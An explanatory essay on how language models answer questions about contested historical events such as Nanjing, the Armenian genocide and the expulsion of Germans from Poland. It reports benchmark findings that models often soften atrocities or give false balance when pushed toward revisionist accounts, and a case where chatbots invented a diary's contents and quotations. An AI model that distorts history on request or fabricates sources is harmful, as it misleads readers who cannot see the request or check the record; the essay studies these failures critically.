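A model can call the event the Armenian genocide and explain that most historians use that term, that no international court has ruled on whether it applies, and that Turkey accepts that the deaths occurred but rejects the word "genocide". It shouldn't say that "Turkey denies the killings", because that misstates Turkey's position and makes the rest of the answer easier to dismiss.

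### How often models get the facts wrong

The largest test of this kind is HistoricalMisinfo. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, paired a factual and a revisionist account of each of 500 events from 45 countries and regions. They used a language model to write eleven prompts about each event, 5,500 in all. One was a plain question, and the other ten were requests for a textbook chapter, a data record, a correction to a newspaper article, a new article, a social media post, a commemorative speech, arguments for a debate, a museum label, a policy brief and a fact check.

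They sent the requests to five models in a neutral version, and again in a version that pushed for the revisionist account, for example by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations". Three model judges decided whether each answer was closer to the factual account, and the majority view counted:

| Model | Non-factual answers to neutral requests (%) | Non-factual answers to revisionist requests (%) |
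|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

Models seldom endorsed the revisionist account when the request was neutral. The judges gave between 0.8% and 4.2% of the non-factual answers their lowest score, which meant that the answer presented the revisionist account as the truth. Far more often, the models softened the facts, for example by calling a famine "agricultural difficulties", or created a false balance by presenting both accounts as equally valid. Softening made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's non-factual answers, and false balance made up 44.7% of Grok 3 mini's. About a quarter of the Qwen3 answers classed as non-factual were mostly factual, with some hedging or minor errors, so the reported rates of non-factual answers include some fairly good ones.

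Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and speeches had the highest failure rates, while fact checks, data records and textbook chapters had some of the lowest. A developer who tests only plain questions will miss many of the failures.

The benchmark tested five small or mid-sized models that are now old, so its rates don't describe current leading models. Most of its events (84.2%) come from China, Russia and the Soviet Union, Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines. The researchers left out Turkey because they already had cases of genocide denial. They did not compare languages.

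No historians helped choose the events or write the accounts, and the entries contain mistakes as a result. One entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual account dates the revolution to 1968. In another, the "revisionist" account is that Japanese textbooks should encourage patriotism, which is an opinion about education. Sorting claims individually would have separated such opinions from false statements.

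The researchers checked the judges against five graduate students on 30 answers. The judges' majority matched the students' majority 86.2% of the time, but with so few answers the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

### Is a requested one-sided text a failure?

Ortu and colleagues call the jump to 80.7–96.9% a "systemic robustness failure", because the models mostly complied instead of refusing or correcting the user. One argument for this view is that users can share a text without the request that produced it, so someone who reads a post denying a famine doesn't know that its author told a model to write it that way. A user who asks for a defence against "false accusations" may also believe the accusations are false, and a model that simply complies will confirm the mistake.

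People have good reasons to ask for one-sided texts. A teacher may want a speech in the style of 1930s propaganda for a class to analyze, and a novelist may need a convincing nationalist character. An Armenian student preparing for a debate should be able to read the Turkish government's strongest arguments. Users who ask for such a text know it is one-sided, so the model hasn't deceived them.

The percentages for the revisionist requests measure only how often answers were closer to the factual account, so an essay that attributes every argument to its supporters can fail along with one that denies an atrocity. The requests also vary in seriousness. The revisionist accounts include both Holocaust denial and China's description of its 1979 invasion of Vietnam as a "self-defensive counterattack".

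A one-sided text may choose what to stress, use one nation's names for events, and argue for one side of a dispute among historians, but it shouldn't state as fact anything the evidence rules out. A patriotic Japanese speech can dwell on the suffering of Japanese soldiers, but it shouldn't claim that nothing happened in Nanjing. If the user needs that denial for a character or a lesson, the model can write it and make clear who is speaking.

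A label at the top is lost if someone copies only the paragraph below it. Models should therefore be stricter with social media posts, which people share individually and which have little room for context, than with a scene in a play.

### False balance and false certainty

"Some historians believe that a massacre took place in Nanjing, while others disagree" is false balance, because it treats denial as about as credible as the evidence that the massacre happened. False certainty is presenting a disputed claim as settled, as in "The Japanese army killed exactly 300,000 people in Nanjing." False certainty is called erasure when the answer also names no rival claim.

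Correcting one error can cause the other. If a developer instructs a model always to give both sides, it will probably hedge about whether the massacre happened as well as how many people died. If the developer tells it to be direct, it may state both as fact. A test therefore needs both established and disputed claims, with separate scores for how often the model presents established claims as open and disputed claims as settled. A model that hedges about everything would score perfectly on the disputed claims and fail all the established ones.

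HistoricalMisinfo mainly measures errors in one direction, because it instructed its judges to penalise only minimising and not to fail an answer for giving a higher death toll than the factual account. This makes sense for catching denial, but training a model on such scores could teach it that the highest number is always safe. Exaggeration can also do harm, as when deniers in Japan used the many errors in Chang's book to attack the evidence for the massacre itself.

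### Whose consensus?

Critics can object that "the consensus of historians" is really the consensus of the countries with the most universities, the best-funded journals and the victorious armies. The Allies, for example, set up the Tokyo tribunal to try the Japanese they had defeated. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their sources are in English or come from Western academic literature. The models they tested did badly on Guinea, where 38.4% of answers about 50 events were non-factual, and they suggest that a shortage of English-language documentation may contribute to such results.

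The objection that a consensus is only a Western view is a good reason not to treat a majority of English-language publications as agreement among historians. On Nanjing, Askew found that English-language research was years if not decades behind research in Japanese. The objection is much weaker when historians accept a claim against their own nation's interest. Japanese researchers collected and published much of the evidence against the Japanese army, including soldiers' diaries, so nobody can reasonably call the massacre a Western story.

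Agreement among historians means less where they can't speak freely. Polish schoolbooks left out Katyn for decades, but that didn't mean Polish historians accepted the Soviet account. A developer can look for work by exiles, research from before or after the restrictions, and documents the government didn't control. If little of this exists, the model should say that the evidence is limited, even if every available book agrees.

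A consensus about the details of an event can also be wrong, and people can correct it without denying the event. Margolin recalls that communist Poland's official figure for Auschwitz was four million dead; historians now usually give about 1.1 million. Most Western historians once put the death toll from the bombing of Dresden at 135,000, and German researchers had reduced this to about 35,000 when Margolin wrote. A commission of historians has since put it at no more than 25,000. The murder of Europe's Jews and the destruction of Dresden remained established throughout. A developer should therefore date each decision about a claim and record the evidence behind it, so that someone can revise a number without reopening the question of whether the event happened.

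## Choosing between one neutral account and several attributed ones

Once a developer has sorted the claims about an event into established and disputed, a model can state the established ones as fact in any answer. It could work the disputed ones into one neutral account, or state a shared core and then name who holds which view on the rest. It could also write out each nation's account in full as parallel narratives, give only one side if the user asks for it, or decline to answer.

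AI researchers discuss part of this choice as pluralistic alignment, which means building models that serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. A model could present the range of reasonable answers (called Overton pluralism), adopt a particular viewpoint when asked, or give each answer as often as people in some population would.

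Matching a population's opinions is useful for simulating a survey but dangerous for answering questions about history. In the student survey that Kasahara described, 6.8% of the Japanese respondents said that the Nanjing Massacre did not take place. A model that matched them would deny the massacre in about 7% of its answers, and a user who asked only once might get a denial.

### One neutral account

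Most people who ask what happened to the Germans of Silesia want an answer without first having to compare national accounts. A single account is short and is the easiest form to keep the same in German and Polish. Wikipedia's volunteers have tried to write neutrally for more than twenty years, and their rules have changed in a way that is relevant to this choice.

Under an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors had to represent all sides of a dispute fairly. The policy did not assume that there was one unbiased, "objective" point of view to write from. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder, argued that editors could do this because what people believe is itself a matter of fact. For example, anyone can check that the Palestinian account in PRIME's book calls Zionism "an imperialist political movement", even though nobody can look up whether it was one. A neutral article in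 this sense has a single narrator and still attributes its disputed judgements.

Larry Sanger, the other founder, wrote in his 2002 draft of the policy that an article must not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Editors now have to give views due weight, which means representing the significant views in reliable sources proportionately and giving little or no space to views with little support there. Sanger objects to this change in one of his *Nine Theses on Wikipedia*. He thinks readers of a neutral article shouldn't be able to tell which side its authors favour.

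If deniers count as a side, the 2002 rule would stop a writer from stating that the Nanjing massacre happened. Due weight avoids that. But Sanger's objection has some force, because whoever decides which sources are reliable can settle a dispute before anyone starts writing. Schoolbooks in communist Poland generally omitted Katyn, yet they must have looked reliable, since historians wrote them and a ministry approved them.

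Editors and developers also have to decide how to divide space among the views. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, bases the attention each view gets on its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. China has about 1.4 billion people and Japan about 123 million, so weighting the two countries by population would give China's official death toll for Nanjing 92% of the space. Weighting by the judgement of historians who know the evidence would give it much less. Developers using such a rule should specify whose acceptance counts.

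*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible – But Here Is How to Approximate It* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that people judge neutrality subjectively, and that training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. An account of the removal of the Germans, for example, has no neutral starting date. The Germans first appear as refugees if it begins in January 1945, and as occupiers if it begins in September 1939.

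They answer that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so a developer can still make an account more neutral. For instance, the developer could ask German and Polish readers to mark every word and omission they consider slanted, then change any of these that the evidence doesn't require.

### A shared core with attributed differences

In 1976, West German educators from rival political camps met in Beutelsbach. The principles that came out of the meeting forbid teachers to overwhelm pupils with an opinion and require them to present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. The case for giving several attributed accounts is similar. A reader who gets only the author's conclusion can't tell that informed people disagree, and so can't weigh the matter independently.

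The phrase "scholarship and politics" is too broad, though. If political controversy were enough to make a claim disputed, a government could turn any crime into an open question by denying it, as the Soviet government denied responsibility for the Katyn massacre until 1990. A model should treat a claim as disputed only when historians dispute it, and report a purely political dispute as a fact about politics. For example, it is true and useful to say that Turkey's government rejects the word "genocide" for the mass killing of Armenians, but that rejection doesn't make the deaths any less certain.

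The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, has long supported teaching history from several perspectives. Its guide for teachers, Stradling's *Multiperspectivity in History Teaching* (2003), treats this as part of a historian's ordinary method. Pupils compare sources from different sides and ask who produced each one and why, which is more demanding than listing views. The German-Polish recommendation on Silesia met this standard because it explained the two ideas of territory behind the two dates. A model can do the same by adding a sentence on why the parties differ.

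Attributing a view to "Poles" or "Germans" hides disagreements within each nation. Naming a narrower group solves this. "Some Polish members of the textbook commission called the word emotional" is more accurate than "Poles reject the word", and easier to check. It is also longer, so an answer has room for only two or three differences described this way.

A model may also leave out views without anyone noticing. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,209 Americans whether eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. On average, the models covered only 35% to 41% of the distinct viewpoints. German and Polish readers could test answers about 1945 in the same way, but only on the disputed claims. A correct answer won't represent the view of someone who denies a massacre, and developers shouldn't try to make it do so.

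### Parallel narratives

A list of differences can separate parts of a story that only make sense together. A reader who learns only that Palestinians call the war of 1948 the Nakba doesn't learn how that name relates to the causes and losses Palestinians remember. A complete account explains those connections. PRIME's founders kept the Israeli and Palestinian accounts apart to give readers this kind of understanding.

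But Israeli and Palestinian teachers wrote PRIME's accounts of their own nations, whereas a model would write both and might exaggerate. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025) analysed how models retell 197 historical events from the viewpoints of two invented people, one affected directly by the event and one indirectly. It checked the retellings for caricature, which means that a retelling is recognisably different from a neutral one (individuation) and amplifies the traits associated with that person's identity (exaggeration).

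The models' retellings differed reliably from neutral ones, and their portrayals of directly affected people were more exaggerated than those of others. The two viewpoints often conflicted, especially on military, political and morally charged events. When speaking as directly affected people, the models also used more passive sentences about institutions and more active ones when emotions were in the foreground. A passive sentence can leave out who did something, as in the Japanese textbook that says Korean women "were sent" to the front.

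Some of the exaggeration may be realistic, since people who lived through a disaster tend to speak about it with more feeling. Researchers would need to compare the models' retellings with real testimony to find out.

*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind for one witness. Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, teaches with a page from the diary of a 16-year-old Japanese girl. The girl wrote about the Battle of Saipan more than a month after it ended, in August 1944. She had never been to the island and was going to school and working in an aircraft factory in Japan. After reading a newspaper report about civilians who had killed themselves on Saipan, she resolved to be "no weaker" than the women who died. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and the page isn't available online.

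Sand asked three chatbots what the girl had written about Saipan. Gemini Pro wrongly described her as a typist on the island. It opened its version of her diary with a line from a soldier's diary that circulates online, and described her shift from pride and duty to "profound disillusionment". ChatGPT invented quotations. DeepSeek correctly answered that there was no known public record of the diary.

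Sand concludes that chatbots flatten the historical record by relying on the most popular sources, so that minority voices disappear. One question to each chatbot can't show how common this is, and a diary that isn't online is an unusually hard case. The real girl took her patriotism partly from a newspaper and kept it, while the invented one lost faith in the war, as many English-speaking readers would probably expect. Even so, this kind of error is a serious problem for parallel narratives, because a "Japanese account" made from such material could be a foreigner's idea of what Japanese people thought.

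A developer can reduce this risk by having the model build each narrative from retrieved documents, name and date those documents, and leave out any quotation it can't trace. If the model can't find documents from one side, it shouldn't write that side's narrative.

### One side's view on request

People can't understand or rebut a view they have never seen in its strongest form. OpenAI accepts this argument, and in its 2025 rules it asks its models to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion when a user requests them. In one example, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. Refusing counts as a violation, and the approved answer first states that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, then makes a case from industrialisation and other policies.

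A one-sided account written on request can mislead people who never saw the request. The request may also come from someone other than the user. OpenAI generally lets companies that build on its models instruct those models to argue from one point of view, and it acknowledges that users may not know this. A company could sell a history tutor that gives only one nation's account, and pupils would take it for the model's own neutral answer.

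OpenAI partly addresses this problem by barring outside parties from introducing biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself. Its usage policies also prohibit some forms of deception. A visible notice that a history tutor follows one country's curriculum would solve most of the problem.

### Declining to answer

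In its 2025 rules, OpenAI rejects silence on sensitive subjects, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising event is "itself a form of agenda" because it supports the status quo. As an example, OpenAI gives two unacceptable answers to a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. One refuses and suggests another topic. The other describes the square's monuments, its parades and the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, but omits the massacre of 1989.

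The answer about monuments is probably worse than a refusal, because someone who gets a refusal at least knows there is something to look up elsewhere. An auditor who counted only refusals would also miss the answer about monuments.

In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) stress the downsides of caution more generally. They write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and they don't want Claude to be helpful in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way".

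The best argument for declining to answer is that giving no answer is better than inventing one. DeepSeek's reply about the diary was the best of the three, and Fisher and colleagues include refusal among their techniques for approximating neutrality. But a lack of evidence for one claim is no reason to avoid the whole event. If a model has no reliable death toll for a village massacre, it can state that and still name the army that carried it out.

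### What the developers' rules leave open

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced its 2025 rules with a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 examples are probably still a fair guide to what the company wants.

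Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 examples have a similar weakness for contested events. Tiananmen is an easy case, because the only question is whether to mention a massacre that certainly happened. None of the rules quoted above determines how many sentences a model should devote to the range of death toll estimates for Nanjing, or which name for the 1948 war should come first.

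The 2025 rules are clearer about the limits of neutrality. Models should generally not take a stance on moral questions, but they should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and answer straightforwardly when there is no valid opposing view. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). This matters for history because users often build one side's claim into the question. If someone asks why Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, the model has to correct the premise before any of the five forms will work.

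Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, since rules can't anticipate every situation. They acknowledge that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate, and they accept that rules make more sense where predictability is critical. Unpredictability is a serious drawback for contested events, because a model that judges each case afresh may judge the same event differently in Korean and Japanese. A few written rules about names, numbers and attribution would fit that exception.

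Both companies present these documents as aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's rules a "north star", and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match their ideals, so a developer who builds on either company's models still has to audit the models.

### One question in four forms

Suppose a user asks what happened to the Germans in Poland after 1945. One neutral account might read:

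> In the last months of the war, millions of Germans fled west from land that became part of Poland in 1945. Polish authorities then forced most of the remaining Germans to leave. These removals had already begun when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union approved them in August 1945. Many Germans died of violence, hunger, cold and disease. Germany had occupied Poland during the war, and more than five million Polish citizens had died.

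An answer with a shared core and attributed differences could keep that paragraph and add:

Germans usually call these events the *Vertreibung*, or expulsion. In the 1970s, some Polish historians objected that the word was emotional, and a joint German-Polish commission described flight, removal and resettlement separately. Estimates of the German dead usually cover all of eastern Europe and run from about 500,000 to 2 million. The lower estimates count documented deaths, while the higher ones come from comparing population totals before and after, so they include people whose fate nobody could establish.

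Parallel narratives would look more like this:

> Many Germans remember losing their homeland. Families whose ancestors had lived in Silesia or Pomerania for centuries had to leave almost everything behind, and children and old people who had committed no crime died on the way. Many Poles remember the end of a war that Germany started. The Allies moved Poland's borders west, and Poles who had lost their own homes to the Soviet Union needed somewhere to live. After the occupation, few Poles could imagine living beside Germans again.

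If the user had instead asked for the case in favour of the removals, for a school debate, the model could write:

> Hitler used the German minority in Poland as a pretext for war. After an occupation that killed millions, no Polish government could have guaranteed the safety of the Germans who remained. Poles arriving from the east needed homes. The victorious powers approved the transfer of the Germans because they hoped it would prevent another war over minorities. Many Germans died in the removals, and these reasons do not excuse their deaths.

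The neutral account is the shortest complete answer, and it makes clear who removed the Germans. Its last sentence is the hardest to get right because some German readers will take it as an excuse for the removals, while many Polish readers would consider the answer dishonest without it. The account also doesn't indicate that the number of dead is disputed.

The added paragraph makes the second answer about twice as long, but it explains what people disagree about and why. It also avoids overstating the disagreement, since nothing in it casts doubt on whether the removals happened.

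The parallel narratives best explain why the subject still upsets people, but they answer this question poorly. Neither account mentions that Polish authorities carried out the removals, and a reader could finish both without any idea of the scale. Both also omit people in Silesia and Masuria who thought of themselves as neither German nor Polish.

The debate speech states no false facts, but it would mislead someone who had simply asked what happened. It presents the Germans as a problem to solve and hardly mentions them as people after the first sentence. A model should write such a speech only on request.

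### What readers take away

In Goldberg's classroom experiment, the lesson on conflicting sources helped later discussions more than presenting two narratives did. This is some reason for models to say who holds each view and explain the evidence, rather than only present the narratives side by side. But the experiment was small, and the pupils had a teacher, which chatbot users don't.

Many people who ask a chatbot about Silesia in 1945 probably have no opinion on it yet, and the answer may be most of what they ever learn about it. A slanted answer can change which facts they know as well as what opinions they form, so a developer who tests answers on readers should measure both.

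### Matching the form to the question

| What the user wants | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An established fact | One neutral account | Who removed the Germans from Silesia after the war? |
| An account of an event that is partly disputed | Shared core with attributed differences | What happened to the Germans in Poland after 1945? |
| An understanding of how each side remembers an event | Parallel narratives from named sources, after a short shared core | Why do Germans and Poles remember 1945 so differently? |
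| An argument, speech or character's voice | One side's view, with a clear indication of whose it is | Write a debate speech defending the removals. |
| Something for which the model has no evidence | Decline that part and answer the rest | What did this girl write in her diary about Saipan? |

When the question doesn't make the user's purpose clear, the best default is for the model to state what the national accounts have in common and then say which country each differing claim comes from. The model can offer the full accounts afterwards to anyone who wants them.

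If there is room for only one sentence, as when a voice assistant reads the answer aloud, the model should state the agreed facts and mention the main dispute: "Polish authorities forced most of the remaining Germans to leave, with the Allies' approval from August 1945, and many died, though historians disagree about how many."

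## What may differ between languages and countries

After choosing a form for the answer about the comfort women, a developer still has to decide whether Japanese, Korean and English readers should all get the same text. A word-for-word translation would keep the facts identical, but it would explain things some readers learned at school and leave unexplained things others have never heard of.

### Should every language get the same answer?

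The argument for giving the same facts in every language is that an event happened in only one way. If a model tells Korean readers that the Japanese army set up the comfort stations and tells Japanese readers that the army had nothing to do with them, one of the answers is wrong. Chatbot users don't know that a second version exists, so they can't compare the two as they could with two history books. Using the same facts everywhere also makes errors easier to find and correct, because a historian's correction to the Korean answer also applies to the Japanese one.

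Requiring the same answer in every language risks making every answer a translation of the English one. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in medicine, where most multilingual tests translate the questions and approved answers from one language and count any difference as the model's mistake. In one case it cites, a test built on Western norms penalised a chatbot for women in India because its advice on breastfeeding left out American federal law. A history model with English as its standard would have a similar problem with Nanjing, where Askew found English-language research far behind research in Japanese. Consistency should therefore mean using the best evidence from every language in every answer.

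The case for adapting answers is that readers know different things and use different names. A German reader may need an answer about medieval Silesia to explain who the Piasts were, which most Polish readers learned as children. If the model explained everything to everyone, readers would have to search for the part they wanted. Readers can also tell from a familiar name that the answer is about the event they asked about.

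Historians in one country often disagree, as they do in Japan about the Nanjing death toll. Under a stronger version of this argument, a model's answer should follow the account that prevails in the culture of the language. To give "the Japanese view", the model would then have to choose among those historians' accounts.

### What a survey about medicine can show

Bui and colleagues put the choice to 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. One option was that the language of a medical question should not influence the answer. The other was that the answer should follow the medical practices of the culture to which the language belongs. The researchers also gave the question to eleven open models, telling each to answer as a member of one of the professions:

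| Group | People | People who chose the same answer in every language (%) | Models playing that group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 170 | 53.7 | 83.6 |
| Language-technology professionals | 121 | 61.2 | 80.0 |
| Anthropologists | 57 | 19.2 | 16.2 |

The medical group split almost evenly overall, though 65% of its German members wanted consistency and 57% of its American members wanted adaptation. The researchers describe the language-technology group as divided too, but its preference for consistency may be real, since it is just larger than the margin of error of about 10 points when the three countries are combined.

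Models chose consistency far more often than the first two groups did. When the researchers gave them no role to play, they still chose it about 70% of the time. Asked whether answers should depend on the language, one model, Aya Expanse, chose adaptation all 20 times in English and all 20 times in German, but consistency all 20 times in Spanish.

The support for adapting answers to the reader's country applies only partly to history. Some medical advice should differ between countries. German-speaking doctors estimate fracture risk from osteoporosis with a tool that uses more than 50 variables, while the American guideline uses one with about ten, and a doctor in Munich needs the German tool. But a drug works the same way in the body in both places. Historical facts such as a death toll or an order to shoot prisoners likewise don't depend on the reader's country.

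The comments people added are more useful for history than the votes. The most common theme, in 13 of 44 relevant comments, was that the content should stay the same but the way of communicating it may change. Neither survey option allowed for that. No historians took part, and the sample could include people from East Asia or the Middle East only if they lived or worked in one of the three countries. Bui and colleagues also found no research on which approach serves users better.

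### A line between wording and substance

A workable rule for history is that vocabulary, background and examples may vary, while facts, numbers and the presence of rival claims may not. For the comfort women, it would work like this:

| Part of the answer | Japanese and Korean versions | May they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Each uses the usual term in its language | Yes, if both state what happened to the women |
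| Background | The Japanese version explains who Kim Hak-sun was (a Korean survivor who testified publicly in 1991), and the Korean one explains who Yohei Kono was (the Japanese official who acknowledged the army's involvement in 1993) | Yes, if both versions mention both people |
| Examples | Each quotes a survivor whose testimony is available in that language | Yes, if the examples support the same point |
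| The army's role | The army had the stations set up | No |
| Number of women | The same range, with the same reasons for the uncertainty | No |
| Rival claims | The disputes over how recruiters obtained the women and what Japan legally owes them | No |

Changing an event's name is harmless only if both names refer to the same event. "July 7 Incident" and "Marco Polo Bridge Incident" both refer to the clash near Beijing in 1937. But the "fall of Nanjing" is the capture of the city, so a model that uses this name for the massacre is referring to a different event.

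Background can also bias an answer. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If only the Japanese answer mentioned this, Japanese readers would learn of a cause that the answer for Americans left out. The model should vary the background only to explain what every version already includes. Every version should include anything that affects who was responsible.

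Two versions can also agree on dates and numbers but differ in how favourably they describe the same people, as in Smirnov's test of ChatGPT. Descriptions that imply a judgement therefore have to count as claims. A developer can look for them by translating both versions into a third language and asking readers from each nation which one is more favourable to their side, and which words make it so.

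### Language is a poor guide to location

Bui and colleagues point out that a medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Similarly, a question in English about Kashmir may come from Delhi, Lahore or London. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, so a model that assumed everyone writing in Russian wanted the Russian government's account would give that account to people whose towns the Russian army has shelled.

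Location is not a reliable guide to nationality either, since a Korean student may be asking from Tokyo. It should matter only for deciding which country's law applies. The safest approach is to let the user's language determine only the wording of the answer, and to choose the background information based on what users reveal about themselves. A user's mention of a history exam in Argentina is a much better guide to what background they need than their language is. If the user reveals nothing, the model can include a short explanation, which takes a reader who doesn't need it only a few seconds to read.

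### When the law takes a side

A memory law protects or forbids certain statements about the past. These laws differ widely:

- Germany punishes people who publicly deny or play down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the peace.
- Switzerland punishes the denial, gross minimisation or attempted justification of any genocide or crime against humanity, according to PILA's *ECtHR confirms conviction for genocide denial breaches freedom of expression* (2015).
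- Russia punishes knowingly false statements about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. In 2016 a court fined Vladimir Luzgin for sharing a text which stated that the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939.
- Turkey punishes insults to the Turkish nation, and prosecutors have used this law against people who wrote about the Armenian genocide.

Someone can therefore risk prosecution in Turkey for calling the killings of Armenians genocide, and in Switzerland for denying that they were genocide. Swiss courts convicted Doğu Perinçek, the chairman of the Turkish Workers' Party, for calling the Armenian genocide "an international lie" at public events in Switzerland in 2005. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), his view was that the deportations and massacres had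 not amounted to genocide. In October 2015 the Court's Grand Chamber held by ten votes to seven that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression, as Voorhoof (2015) explains in *Case Law, Strasbourg*.

The majority found that his statements "could not be seen as a call for hatred, violence, or intolerance", as quoted by Massis Post. They also found that he had not harmed the dignity of Armenians badly enough to require a response under criminal law. The dissenting judges called the genocide "a clearly established fact", but argued that the real issue was whether a state may punish someone for insulting the memory of the victims. They thought it may, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

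The Court has accepted laws against Holocaust denial. In an interview with *Agos*, the legal scholar Sévane Garibian explains that the Grand Chamber justified this by the history of the countries concerned, more than by how well established the Holocaust is. A developer therefore can't use the law to decide what is true. Perinçek's victory means that Switzerland should not have convicted him, but it doesn't make his claim better supported or oblige a chatbot to give it equal space.

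China regulates AI services as well as individual speakers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to that public (translation by ETO AGORA). Article 4 requires providers to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbids incitement to subvert state power (translation by Sidley, 2023). Such broad wording gives companies a reason to remove more than the state would punish. But the rules depend on where a company offers its service, so they don't justify giving Beijing's account to a user in Singapore just because the question was in Chinese.

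A Chinese column by 道中华, *5000日元一条的“历史”，究竟是谁在信啊？* (2026), urges AI platforms to set "red lines" around major historical verdicts and the reputations of heroes. It objects to answers that describe settled events as disputed, which is a fair complaint when an answer treats the Nanjing Massacre as an open question. But the column also lists "New Qing History" among the erroneous views that people feed to models. Historians still debate this academic school, which stresses the Manchu character of China's last dynasty. Setting red lines around both subjects would suppress that debate as well as protect the established fact of the massacre.

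### China's accusation against Japan

Governments also try to influence what models tell people abroad. In October 2026 People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published *Japan's use of AI to distort history demands global vigilance* by Wu Xian, a researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The article claims that leading models, when asked in Japanese, reduce the Nanjing Massacre to the "fall of Nanjing". Wu blames Japanese right-wing groups for putting biased accounts into training data, and accuses the Japanese government of building a distorted AI system of its own.

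The claim about the models is easy to test, but Wu doesn't name a model, give any questions or cite a count of answers. The audit by the Japan Institute of International Affairs found that answers about current disputes changed with the language, but that doesn't show that anyone tampered with the training data.

Part of the claim about paid propaganda has better evidence. Wu writes that right-wing operators pay about 5,000 yen for a 30-second video promoting historical revisionism. *日本投入560亿日元专门抹黑中国，用AI伪造视频、篡改侵华历史* (于, 2026) reports that a commentary by China's Ministry of State Security, which cites Japan's *Asahi Shimbun*, gives the same price. Asia Times also cites *Asahi* in reporting that one client posted at least 14 job advertisements for "China-critical", "anti-China" or "Japan-praising" videos. The platform removed one such listing in December 2025. In Asia News Network's *Videos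 plagiarised, reposted with false subtitles claiming Japan’s ‘Ryukyu belongs to China’*, a company admits putting a false video on YouTube and defends it as entertainment.

Paid anti-Chinese videos exist, but the motive may often be money. Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers... AI-Driven Anti-Chinese Content Spreads in Japan* describes people making them for clicks and profit. None of these reports shows that the videos entered a model's training data or changed its answers about the war.

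Wu accuses the government of deliberately starting the data collection for Gennai, an AI system for civil servants, in May 1947, and so excluding records of Japanese aggression, including the judgments of the Tokyo trials. Japan's Digital Agency (2026), in *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況*, does list a purchase of the Official Gazette starting from 3 May 1947, the day the present constitution took effect. This leaves out the emperor's surrender announcement of August 1945, which the Gazette printed. But the agency gives that date only for the Gazette, which is one part of the collection. The Tokyo tribunal delivered its judgment in November 1948, so a 1947 starting date can't exclude it.

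The Digital Agency provides Gennai to about 180,000 government employees, although Wu also calls it part of "publicly accessible AI knowledge systems". According to the agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), it won't release the data collection with the software it publishes, and its contracts bar developers from training models on what employees type or receive.

Chen Jingjing's *日本はガバメントAIに何を入力したのか* (2026), published in Japanese on the *People's Daily* website, makes the more careful argument that civil servants will use Gennai to draft white papers and reports, and that other models may then learn from the published texts. This could happen with any government's documents. The Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026) describes a Gennai tool that searches the minutes of parliament so that new answers don't contradict old ones. Such a tool will tend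 to repeat the official position, whatever that is.

Chen thinks the missing records will distort Gennai's account of the war, especially because the system uses Anthropic's Claude, which Chen considers biased against China. But leaving documents out of a search collection doesn't erase what Claude learned about the war in pretraining. To find out whether Gennai's answers are distorted, someone would have to ask it about Nanjing with and without the collection.

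In December, China Military Online published *Stay vigilant against Japan's new digital and AI-driven "whitewashing" tactics* (2026), which is much the same article and also by Wu. A model that searches the web will now find the accusation on several sites and could wrongly treat this as confirmation. It should count Wu's articles as a single source. If a user asks whether Japan distorts history through AI, the model can answer that Chinese state media claim it does, that paid anti-Chinese videos exist, and that the published evidence doesn't show that anyone in Japan has changed a major model's account of the war.

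### What map services did

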